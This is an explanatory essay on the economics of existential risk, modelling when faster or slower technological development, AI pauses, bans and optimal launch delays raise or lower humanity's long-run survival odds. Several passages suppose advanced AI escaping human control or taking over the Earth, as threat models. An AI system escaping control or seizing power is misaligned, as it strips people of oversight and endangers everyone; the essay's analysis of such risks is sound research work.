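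The same goes for a launch that somebody is bound to carry out eventually. Even if the government in the earlier example knows that its machine will be switched on sooner or later, ten years of work would still cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%.

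## When does faster development raise the total risk?

The result that faster development can't make catastrophe more likely depends on two assumptions. One is that a given level of technology is no more dangerous when civilisation moves through it faster. The other is that everything affecting risk, including safeguards, arrives sooner by the same amount. If either is false, faster development can lower the chance of long-run survival.

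### Risk that grows with speed

Let g be the speed of development, in steps of technology per year. (This is not the g in Jones's model, which was a gain in consumption.) Suppose the transition risk per year is c × g^ζ, where c is a constant and ζ, the Greek letter zeta, measures how sharply the danger rises with speed. Each step takes 1/g years, so the risk per step is

c × g^ζ × (1/g) = c × g^(ζ − 1).

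Going faster lowers the risk of each step if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a more general version of this formula, in which the danger can also depend on how advanced the technology is.

If the earlier programme of 100 experiments runs at one experiment a year, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving it is 90.5% whatever ζ is. At ten experiments a year, that chance depends heavily on ζ.

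| ζ | Hazard rate at ten experiments a year | Chance of surviving all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32% a year | 96.9% |
| 1 | 1% a year | 90.5% |
| 2 | 10% a year | 36.8% |

One possible reason for ζ to be above 1 is that faster development leaves less testing for each step. Suppose a country has a fixed number of inspectors, so doubling the speed halves the tests per step. If halving the tests doubles the chance of missing a fatal flaw, the risk per step doubles and ζ is 2.

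Faster development can also raise the total risk by giving people less time to repair their mistakes. Suppose every new technology has a flaw that takes a year to find and fix, and a catastrophe happens only when two unrepaired flaws combine. Doubling the speed of development doubles the number of unrepaired flaws at any moment and roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The hazard rate therefore quadruples, and ζ is again 2.

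Competition can raise speed and danger together, since skipping tests may be the quickest way to get ahead of a rival. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Once the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. But whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster, given that AGI arrives, depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The same gain in speed can therefore come with more danger or less, depending on how firms divide their resources between speed and safety. This gives reason to doubt that a single fixed ζ could describe a whole industry.

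A hazard rate that rises during an acceleration doesn't show that ζ is above 1, or even that speed matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an analysis of growth and extinction risk under transformative AI, includes a scenario in which the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Faster growth raises the hazard rate sooner in this scenario, but the rate depends on the level of consumption, not on how quickly consumption is growing. If consumption kept growing forever, catastrophe would be certain at any speed, and faster growth would only make it happen sooner.

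### The safest speed

In practice civilisation faces state risk as well, which favours going faster. Let s be the state risk per year and let ζ be 2. The hazard rate is then s + cg² a year, and since each step takes 1/g years, the risk per step is

s/g + cg.

At a very low speed the first term is large, because civilisation spends so long at each step. At a very high speed the second term is large. To find the speed with the lowest risk, we set the derivative with respect to g to zero:

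−s/g² + c = 0, so g = √(s/c).

For illustration, suppose s is 0.2%, c is 0.05%, and civilisation has to take 100 more steps before it is safe.

| Steps per year | State risk per step | Transition risk per step | Chance of surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.025% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 77.9% |
| 8 | 0.025% | 0.4% | 65.4% |

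The safest speed is two steps a year, where the two kinds of risk are equal. So if ζ is 2, slowing down reduces the total risk when more of this year's risk comes from introducing new technologies than from living with existing ones. For any ζ above 1, slowing down helps when the transition risk exceeds the state risk divided by ζ − 1. At a ζ of 1.1, the transition risk would have to be more than ten times the state risk. If ζ is 1 or less and there is any state risk, there is no safest speed, because going faster always reduces the total risk.

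The safest speed is proportional to the square root of the state risk. If the state risk in the example were a hundred times smaller, at 0.002% a year, the safest speed would be ten times lower, at one step every five years. A civilisation taking one step a year should then slow down, although it should speed up in the original example. Bostrom's judgement that the state risk before AI is low compared with the risk of AI itself would therefore support slowing down if ζ is well above 1.

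Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion in their December 2025 revision. In a passage that 2PM quotes, they write that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which corresponds to a ζ above 1. The growth rate with the lowest total risk can then be finite. People have to choose between consumption and safety only above that rate, since below it, according to the abstract, faster development improves both.

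In the table, slower progress is safer at every speed above two steps a year, whereas 2PM takes the paper to show that it is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". The safest speed is above zero, but we don't know whether the world is currently above or below it, because nobody has measured s, c or ζ well enough.

Without any state risk, the safest choice is to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that this holds in their model of pure transition risk even where faster growth is safer than slower growth. As with Jones's experiments, stopping cancels the later steps, which slowing down would only postpone.

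### If people respond by taking more care

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) examine whether a brief acceleration raises or lowers cumulative transition risk, but they don't calculate a safest speed. If nobody changes the safeguards, the answer depends only on whether ζ is above or below 1. They then add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. When faster development makes the world more dangerous, safety is worth more, so the planner gives up more consumption for it, and the hazard rate rises by less than g^ζ.

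How much less depends on two numbers. One is β, which measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to a sacrifice of consumption. The other is γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, then once the planner has reacted, the hazard rate grows as speed to the power

ζ × (γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1).

The simulation of state risk uses β = 2 and γ = 1.5, which would make this exponent a fifth of ζ. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed would quadruple the hazard rate under fixed rules, but raises it by only 32% after the planner reacts. Because civilisation also spends half as long at each level of technology, the total risk at those levels falls by about a third. With these values of β and γ, acceleration would raise the total risk only if ζ were above 5.

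This result requires a planner who is already giving up consumption for safety. Before that, the threshold is still 1. It also requires safety measures that work against many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens cuts the risk from ten experiments by the same proportion as the risk from one, so it is cheaper to run the experiments together. Protective equipment doesn't work like this, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the model is "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk, and they think other plausible models would probably not give the same result.

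A more serious problem is that every version of this model assumes a single planner, and in reality no one is in charge. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that fear of falling behind a rival, or of being conquered, can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people are. *Book Review* quotes him as saying that a well-coordinated world would have invested enough in surveillance and protective equipment after the SARS outbreak to stop COVID-19. If rivals respond to faster development by taking less care, which is the opposite of the planner's reaction, the hazard rate rises by more than g^ζ.

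### When the safeguards don't speed up

Even if speed does no harm in itself, an acceleration can bring dangers forward and leave the safeguards behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is

δ = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2).

A is the level of technology, and a higher level always means more danger. The factor x represents policies and tools that make the world safer over time, regardless of A. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5). The cumulative risk is then 2, so the probability of survival is 13.5%.

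If technology alone speeds up, so that A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate becomes (1 + t)^(−0.5). It still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

The outcome is very different if the safeguards speed up too. On the faster path, technology at time t has reached the level it would otherwise have reached at time (1 + t)³ − 1. If x moves ahead on the same schedule, it becomes (1 + t)^(−6).

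| What speeds up | Hazard rate | Cumulative risk | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 + t)^(−1.5) | 2 | 13.5% |
| Technology only | (1 + t)^(−0.5) | infinite | 0% |
| Technology and safeguards | (1 + t)^(−4.5) | 0.29 | 75.1% |

The acceleration in this example is extreme, since technology gets further and further ahead of its old schedule, but a smaller one can still do harm. If A were twice as high at every date, the cumulative risk would double to 4 and the survival probability would fall to 1.8%.

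So it matters which safeguards take time that faster technology can't shorten. Institutional safeguards often do. Governments have to negotiate a treaty, train inspectors and find out whether the rules work, and election cycles don't get shorter when computers get faster. Some research also takes a long time because each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before, and a study of what happens to people ten years after an exposure takes ten years. Other safeguards do speed up with technology. Better biology produces vaccines and disease detection sooner, and more computing power allows more simulated tests in the same week.

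*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this distinction to an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable systems and safety research. The transition risk in this model doesn't depend on speed, so slowing down would by itself only add state risk. Delay can still help because safety knowledge accumulates over time and makes every later system less dangerous. Devoting more computing power to safety speeds up this learning, but much less than proportionally. Raising the share from 5% to 100%, a 20-fold increase, multiplies the rate of learning by only 2.74.

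In Gan's main scenario, the danger from the most advanced system has to fall by a factor of about 57 to meet a cap of roughly 5% a month. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, this takes at least 17.2 months, almost as long as the 18 months in which the company could develop the system at full speed. These numbers are illustrative estimates based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan's own assumptions. Gan also cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years ago. If so, safety research may keep pace better than the scenario implies.

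Yudkowsky has argued the opposite. *Book Review* attributes to him the claims that many people working at once can build an unsafe AGI more easily than a safe one, and that extra computing power helps the unsafe kind more. If both are true, general economic growth speeds up unsafe AGI more than safe AGI, and slower growth would be better.

Regulators may not know how much they will learn just by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study technologies that people learn about both by using them on a larger scale and by waiting. They find that an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a technology can scale up in a given time, gives the best worst-case guarantee across all such ways of learning.

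### Changing the order

An unbalanced change of pace can also make the world safer. The government's ten-year delay had this effect because its engineers kept working while the machine stayed off. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a general policy of this kind, called "differential technological development", in which societies would try to delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. Ord supports the idea in *The Precipice*, arguing that it may be possible to speed up protection even where preventing a risky technology is too difficult.

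The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the pace of research. Suppose a new technique for engineering pathogens adds 0.5% a year to the hazard rate until someone develops a vaccine that works against all such pathogens. If the vaccine comes 20 years after the technique, the chance of surviving the gap is 90.5%. Doubling the pace of all research shortens the gap to ten years and raises the chance to 95.1%. Bringing only the vaccine forward by ten years, or delaying only the technique by ten, has the same effect. If the vaccine comes first, the technique adds no risk.

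People can also reduce the risk without choosing between particular inventions. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests flattening the risk curve by spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues at the same rate. The commenter thinks people worried about existential risk mostly do this already, rather than trying to slow growth.

The usual objection is that dangerous and protective uses are hard to separate. Research on how a virus spreads may help people design both vaccines and weapons. The same difficulty affects rules for AI companies. Gan points out that regulators can enforce a minimum share of computing power for safety research only if they can observe how companies classify their computing. A company could label work as safety research when it mainly makes its systems more capable.

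However, the separation doesn't have to be perfect. In the vaccine example, a research project that brings the vaccine forward by three years and the dangerous technique by one shortens the gap by two years. If those numbers are reversed, the project does harm. Funders need to estimate the difference between the two effects, which may be very hard before the research is done.

A commenter on *Book Review* raises a more basic objection, that safety isn't a commodity people can produce to offset danger elsewhere. On this view, everyone has to avoid doing anything unsafe. That seems right for a danger with no possible defence, where only delaying or preventing the dangerous technology helps, but wrong for pathogens that a vaccine can stop.

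The government's machine is an especially hard case because the same device creates both the danger and the protection. The government can't get the protection sooner without also facing the danger sooner, but it can still decide whether to launch before or after the work that would make the machine safer.

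## Can a delay end in a lasting safe state?

The government can leave its machine off for ten years, but then it must either launch it or keep waiting. The value of the delay depends mostly on that later choice. Suppose the launch risk today is 20% instead of 10%, which makes waiting more attractive, and the background risk is still 0.2% a year. A successful launch still removes all later danger, so launching now gives an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe for good. A delay can end in four ways.

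| How the delay ends | Example | Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The same gamble later | launch in year 10 at 20% risk | 78.4% |
| A safer launch | launch in year 10 at 10% risk | 88.2% |
| Stable abstention | no launch, and background risk falls by 2% a year for ever | 90.5% |
| A bad order that nobody can undo | no launch, and a permanent tyranny enforces the ban | 0% |

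The last row scores zero even if billions of people live on under the tyranny, because a complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects counts as an existential catastrophe.

The first two rows differ in what people do while they wait. Gan examines one proposal for pausing AI in which a company stops improving its systems and gives all its computing power to customers. None of it goes to safety research, so the company faces much the same gamble when the pause ends. Existing systems also stay in use, so the state risk from them continues. In another version, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops the same systems at the original pace, with any spare computing power still going to safety. In Gan's illustrative scenario, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed.

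The next section discusses how long it is worth waiting for a safer launch. The other two endings do not require a launch.

### What abstention requires

If the background risk stays at 0.2% a year, a civilisation that never launches has a chance of e^(−0.002t) of lasting t years. This falls to 80% when

t = ln(1.25) / 0.002 ≈ 112 years.

After that, abstention falls behind, as it did after about 53 years when the launch risk was 10%.

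Now suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.2% and falls by 2% a year. Its total over all future time is 0.002 / 0.02 = 0.1, so the chance that catastrophe never comes is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. Abstention then beats a launch with a 20% risk over any time horizon. The same is true if the hazard rate falls by anything more than about 0.9% a year, which means it halves in less than about 77 years.

But the hazard rate has to keep falling. If it falls by 2% a year for fifty years and then levels off at about 0.07% a year, the civilisation that abstained falls behind after about 267 years. After fifty years of steady improvement, most people would probably believe that abstention had worked.

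The hazard rate can't fall to zero if asteroids and supervolcanoes remain a threat. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to estimate how large this natural risk could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, so a higher rate is unlikely but possible. The genus *Homo* is roughly ten times as old as our species, and its longer record gives a likely upper limit of one in 870,000 a year.

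If the background risk falls by 2% a year towards this natural floor, abstention stays ahead of the 20% launch for about 107,000 years, but for only about 1,200 years if human-made dangers keep the floor at 0.01% a year. We can't infer from the fossil record which floor to expect, because our ancestors never faced nuclear or biological war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no similar guarantee for such risks.

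(Strictly speaking, any permanent floor makes cumulative risk infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risk out of their models, so survival there means lasting until some natural catastrophe ends humanity instead.)

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the best-known reason to expect existential risk to fall. In a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*, Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and, almost at once, the means to destroy themselves. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through the time of perils, while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit and later Ord explained what this would mean for people who care about the distant future. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the safe state that follows "existential security", where existential risk is low and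 stays low.

Thorstad doubts that we have good grounds for expecting such a change, and he shows how much depends on it. In his simplest model, every century of civilisation is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% a century, which is close to the government's 0.2% a year, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries like this one.

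The value of a safer launch depends on how much risk remains afterwards. If ten years of work cut the launch risk from 20% to 10%, the expected gain is a tenth of the future that would follow a successful launch. If civilisation still faces a 20% risk every century after that launch, its future lasts four centuries on average, and a tenth of that is 40 years. If only natural risk remains, at the upper limit of one in 870,000 a year, the average future lasts 870,000 years, and a tenth of that is 87,000 years.

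The dangerous period must also be short. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do. In his model of the time of perils, the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts for two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts for twenty.

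Sagan and Ord both hope that the danger will pass as humanity's wisdom catches up with its power, but Thorstad finds this explanation weak. Ord's examples of greater wisdom include unity and patience, and Thorstad examines both. A country with 5% of the world's population would consider twenty times as many people if it acted for humanity instead of for itself. India and China, which each have more than 15%, would consider less than seven times as many. Even if unity cut the hazard rate by the full factor of twenty, from 0.2% to 0.01% a year, and the rate then stayed there, abstention would still fall behind the 20% launch after about 2,200 years. Governments could also become more patient, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

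Settling other planets is another popular answer. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, so space settlement would protect people well against natural catastrophes. But Ord puts natural risk over the next century at only one in 10,000, out of a total risk of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine able to take over the Earth. Settlements light years apart might be safer from each other's disasters, but we probably won't have them for thousands of years.

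He sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, which he thinks is too complicated to settle in the same paper. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, one reader objects that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another, Wei Dai, argues that the danger should fall once civilisation has developed nearly all the technology it ever could, because it would then face no new surprises and could build defences against every known threat. A third commenter thinks AI systems might escape human control in any century, as long as they remain more capable than people.

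If AI is what makes the world safe, abstaining from it gives up the safe state too. Abstaining also gives up the safe state in Wei Dai's argument, since a civilisation that refuses to build advanced AI has not finished developing technology. Both arguments give reasons to expect a good launch to end in lasting safety, and so to wait for a safer launch. Someone who favours permanent abstention needs a different reason to expect the danger to fall.

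Thorstad shows that the usual arguments for a time of perils are weak. But the hopeful case can still dominate the decision, just as the chance that doom is avoidable did earlier. If there is a 1% chance that a good launch leaves only natural risk, that possibility alone makes the ten-point cut in launch risk worth 870 years, compared with 40 years if the risk stays at 20% a century. The hopeful case stops dominating the calculation only if its probability is below about one in 2,200. (As before, this gives future years the same weight as present ones.)

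### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect risk to fall even if people don't become wiser or care much about the distant future. People value safety more as they get richer, as in Jones's model, so they eventually spend enough on it to reduce the danger. The resulting pattern, in which risk rises and then falls, is the "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the idea in environmental economics that pollution does the same as a country gets richer. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity*, a plain-language account of the argument, suggests that the world is still on the rising part of the curve because people coming out of poverty have overwhelmingly put consumption first.

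In the model, the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

A is the level of technology and also the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, so consumption is C = A × x. The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the danger. The exponent α measures how quickly the danger grows with technology if people take no precautions, and β measures how strongly it falls when they give up consumption.

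If α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard rate doubles when technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible. If they instead keep consumption where it was and spend the whole gain on safety, x is a half, x^β is a quarter, and the hazard rate is 2 × ¼, half what it was before. This works whenever β is greater than α. If β is less than or equal to α, people can't lower the hazard rate without becoming poorer, and they can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

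Even if people can afford safety, they have to want it enough. The model measures the benefit of consumption by

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

where γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (At γ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C.) The scale puts utility at zero when C = 1, the level at which life is no better than death. With γ = 1.5, a person who consumes 4 has a utility of 1. Quadrupling consumption to 16 raises this to 1.5, and quadrupling it again to 64 raises it to only 1.75. Utility can never exceed 2, however rich people become. So at a consumption of 16, death would cost a person 1.5, while becoming four times richer would add only 0.25.

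The planner gives up consumption until a further small sacrifice would cost as much as the safety it buys. This gives

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × W, so δ = C^(1−γ) / (βW),

where W is the value the planner puts on civilisation's whole future, after discounting later years for impatience. If γ is above 1, W has a ceiling because utility does. Once W is near that ceiling, δ falls as consumption grows. With γ = 1.5, the hazard rate halves every time consumption quadruples.

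If γ is below 1, utility has no ceiling. W then grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the two cancel and the hazard rate settles at a constant above zero. If γ equals 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that support a γ above 1.

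In the simulation that gave a survival probability of about 65%, technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls. It rises at first because the planner is not yet willing to give up any consumption for safety. Some of the numbers were chosen to make the curve easy to see, so this isn't a forecast.

If a civilisation that never launched the government's machine had a 65% chance of survival, launching today at a 20% risk would be better. Abstaining would be safer only if the launch risk were above 35%. So a hazard rate that rises and then falls can make abstaining survivable without making it the best option. In the simulation, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year.

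The curve also depends on continued growth. If technology grew in proportion to t^k instead of exponentially, survival with the simulation's parameter values would be possible only if k were above 5. A ban could also slow the growth that was supposed to make abstention safe, since the banned technology might be the one that would have made the civilisation rich. But in the model, growth of 2% a year without advanced AI would be enough.

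### Thorstad's objections and the reply

Thorstad calls the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he raises three objections to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, in which consumption increases the danger and a separate safety sector reduces it. Thorstad points out that the people most worried about existential risk mainly fear engineered pandemics and AI, which become more dangerous as technology advances, regardless of how much people consume.

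He also doubts that spending more on safety always makes people safer. Full protection from asteroids would require a way to deflect them, but the same technology could send an asteroid towards the Earth, so Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* similarly suspects that the 2020 result depends mainly on the assumption that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast, but hadn't checked.

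Finally, the model assumes that society divides its resources optimally. Safety benefits every country, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. Politicians facing an election also have little reason to protect people who will live centuries from now.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. That seems right about his first objection, because the curve still appears in the new formula, where the danger grows directly with technology.

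The reply is less convincing on the second. The condition that β is greater than α guarantees that people can always buy more safety without becoming poorer, and the asteroid example calls that into question. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend the condition by arguing that if it fails, catastrophe is unavoidable at any speed of growth, so the case doesn't affect whether growth should be faster or slower. But it does affect whether the government should launch. If spending on safety can't keep up with the dangers of new technology, abstaining can't lead to a safe state, and a launch that removes those dangers may be the only way to reach one.

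Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely concede the third objection. Their conclusion applies to the extent that governments do or eventually will weigh safety against consumption as the planner does, and they cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from that. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this figure probably greatly underestimates the consumption people give up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures against smaller disasters. The model therefore explains why the danger could fall, but it doesn't show that governments will adopt the policies needed to reduce it.

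### A ban with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI that might last for generations. Whether so long a delay makes sense depends mostly on how dangerous a launch would be. Their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a launch risk close to 100% with anything like present methods. If the risk is 95%, then for about 1,500 years a civilisation that abstains is more likely to be alive than one that launches, even if the background risk never falls below 0.2% a year. If 200 years of research brought the launch risk down to 20%, waiting that long would raise the chance of long-run survival from 5% to 54%.

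But if the launch risk today is only 20%, the same 200-year delay is a mistake, because it lowers the chance of survival from 80% to 67% even if the eventual launch is perfectly safe. So people who agree about the background risk can still reach opposite conclusions about the ban if they disagree about today's launch risk.

A permanent ban can also be the better choice for people who don't think catastrophe is nearly certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds cases in which a typical person, weighing the benefits of transformative AI against the danger of extinction, would prefer never to develop it. But that choice can be rational for the person without giving humanity the best chance of lasting forever.

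The usual political objection is that enforcing an effective ban would require a dangerous amount of power. Inspectors would have to find forbidden computing anywhere in the world, and somebody would have to stop any country that refused to comply. That power could produce the unending totalitarian regime Ord warned of. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article, describes his "world in chains", in which surveillance and indoctrination make resistance impossible. Wei Dai's defence against every known threat would also include surveillance, so it too could trap the civilisation it was meant to protect.

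This danger needn't be large to change the answer. With the background risk falling by 2% a year, abstention gives a 90.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe from other causes. If there is also a 12% chance that the ban leads to permanent tyranny, the chance of avoiding both falls to just under 80%, and abstention loses its advantage over launching now. The risk of tyranny can also be a state risk. If there is a constant 0.05% chance each year that the enforcers seize permanent power, abstention becomes worse than launching now after about 250 years. The institutions that enforce the ban therefore have to become safer over time, as the rest of the world does.

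A launch could end in tyranny too, since whoever controls the machine may gain enormous power. According to *AI acceleration*, Aschenbrenner worries about authoritarian control especially if China develops superintelligence first. A fair comparison has to include the possibility of tyranny in the 20%. A ban on advanced AI might even make lasting tyranny harder, because it would deny tyrants a powerful tool for watching and controlling people. That argument fails if the enforcers secretly keep the technology.

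A ban might also last too long without becoming tyrannical. Suppose civilisation stays free and safe but never gets the benefits a good launch would have brought. If that future is worth less than about 88% of the future after a good launch, a 90.5% chance of it has a lower expected value than an 80% chance of the better one. Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe might even include a permanent ban if the lost potential were large enough.

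A ban would be less dangerous if it expired unless many governments agreed to renew it. Any one government would then find it harder to make the ban permanent, but the ban would also be more likely to lapse before anyone had made the machine safer. If it lapsed after fifty years and somebody launched the machine at the original 20% risk, the chance of long-run survival would be 72.4%, assuming a constant background risk. That is worse than launching today, but far better than a permanent tyranny.

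## How long is it worth waiting for a safer launch?

In the original example, ten years of work cut the launch risk from 10% to 5%, and waiting was better than launching at once. But the engineers could also stop after five years or carry on for another ten, and the old dangers would keep adding up for as long as they waited.

Bostrom credits a minimalist model of this choice to Binder (2021). The model keeps the assumptions of the original example but lets civilisation launch at any date. The only goal is to maximise the chance of long-run survival, so the model ignores the benefits people miss while they wait, which are a tiny share of a long future.

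### When to stop waiting

If civilisation launches at time t, it has to survive first the wait and then the launch. With a constant background risk δ, its chance of doing both is

L(t) = e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting helps for as long as L is rising. Differentiating gives

dL/dt = e^(−δt) × [−dp/dt − δ(1 − p)],

which is positive when

(−dp/dt) / (1 − p) > δ.

Waiting another year is worthwhile if the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds that year's background risk. For example, if the launch risk is 20% and falls by one percentage point in a year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 81%, a gain of 1.25%. Waiting that year is then worthwhile if the background risk is below 1.25% a year.

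To get a waiting time from this rule, we need to know how the launch risk falls. The simplest assumption is that it falls at a constant proportional rate r, so that p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the launch risk today. Then −dp/dt is rp, and civilisation should stop waiting when

rp / (1 − p) = δ, or p = δ / (δ + r).

This is the best launch risk. Setting p₀e^(−rt) equal to it gives the best wait:

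t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(δ + r)/δ].

If the answer is negative, the launch risk is already low enough and the best wait is zero.

The proportional gain in the rule is different from r. A 5% yearly fall in the launch risk removes one percentage point when the risk is 20%, but only a tenth of a point when it is 2%. Even if the engineers keep up the same rate of progress, each extra year removes less launch risk, and eventually it removes less than the background risk adds.

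### An example with a 20% launch risk

Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 5% a year. Launching now gives an 80% chance of long-run survival.

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| 0.2% | 33 years | 3.8% | 90.0% |
| 0.5% | 16 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 1% | 3.6 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
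| 1.25% or more | none | 20% | 80.0% |

At a background risk of 0.1%, waiting 46 years cuts the total chance of catastrophe by about two thirds, and most of the remaining risk comes from the wait rather than the launch. At 1%, the wait is short and brings little benefit.

Missing the best launch date by a few years makes little difference to the chance of survival. At a background risk of 0.1%, the first ten years of waiting achieve about half of the possible gain, raising the chance of survival to 87.0%. Launching after 30 years gives 92.7% and launching after 60 gives 93.2%, so a government that missed the best date by 15 years would lose less than one percentage point. The same was true for the government in the original example, whose launch risk halved every ten years (an r of about 6.9%). Its best wait was 18 years instead of ten, but the extra eight years would have raised its chance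 of survival only from 93.1% to 93.7%.

If r is zero, waiting only adds risk. As safety progress gets faster, the best wait first lengthens and then shortens. With a launch risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1%, the best wait is zero until r exceeds 0.4%. It rises to about 80 years when r is around 1.2%, then falls to 18 years when r is 20%, because the engineers finish most of their work sooner. Bostrom finds the same pattern when he applies a similar model to the deaths of individuals.

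Waiting more than 223 years can't be worthwhile in this case, however fast safety improves, because the background risk over that time would by itself exceed 20%.

### Which dangers count as background risk?

Some of the dangers people face while they wait would still be there after a successful launch. Suppose there is an extra yearly risk m that the machine can't remove. Over a long period of H years, the chance of survival is

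e^(−(δ+m)t) × (1 − p) × e^(−m(H−t)) = e^(−mH) × e^(−δt) × (1 − p).

The factor e^(−mH) is the same whatever the launch date, so m doesn't affect how long it is best to wait. If a launch would remove only half of the risk from nuclear war, only that half belongs in δ. Disasters from which civilisation would recover don't belong in δ, however many people they kill.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) was an early attempt to compare the risk of launching AI with the other risks that AI might remove. It took the other risks from Ord's *The Precipice*.

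| Danger | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe per century |
|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |

McAleese treats the first five as state risks, and they add up to only about 0.003% a year. He guesses that a year of research would cut the launch risk of superintelligence by a whole percentage point, which is roughly 300 times as much. If these were the only other dangers, waiting would clearly be right. He even suggests that humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. (It would accumulate about 3%.)

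The last three dangers change the comparison because together they come to about 8% a century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that would be about 0.09% a year, nearly thirty times the state risks. But McAleese classes them as step risks from future technologies, so they may not be spread evenly. He describes a "reordering" strategy, in which people build superintelligence first and then use it to get through the other transitions safely. However, they would have less time to make the superintelligence safe.

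Binder's model can show when reordering makes sense. Suppose a new biological technology will arrive in 30 years and carry a one-off 5% chance of ending civilisation, unless a successful launch comes first. The rest of the background risk is 0.01% a year, and the launch risk again starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year. Launching just before the technology arrives gives a 95.3% chance of survival. Accepting the 5% risk and launching at the best date afterwards gives 93.9%, so the government should launch first. If the technology arrives in ten years, launching first gives only 87.8%, so it is better to accept the 5% risk and keep making the launch safer. Launching first is better only if the technology is more than about 25 years away. A government that compared only the next year's gains and losses would miss this deadline, because the danger doesn't appear in δ until the technology arrives.

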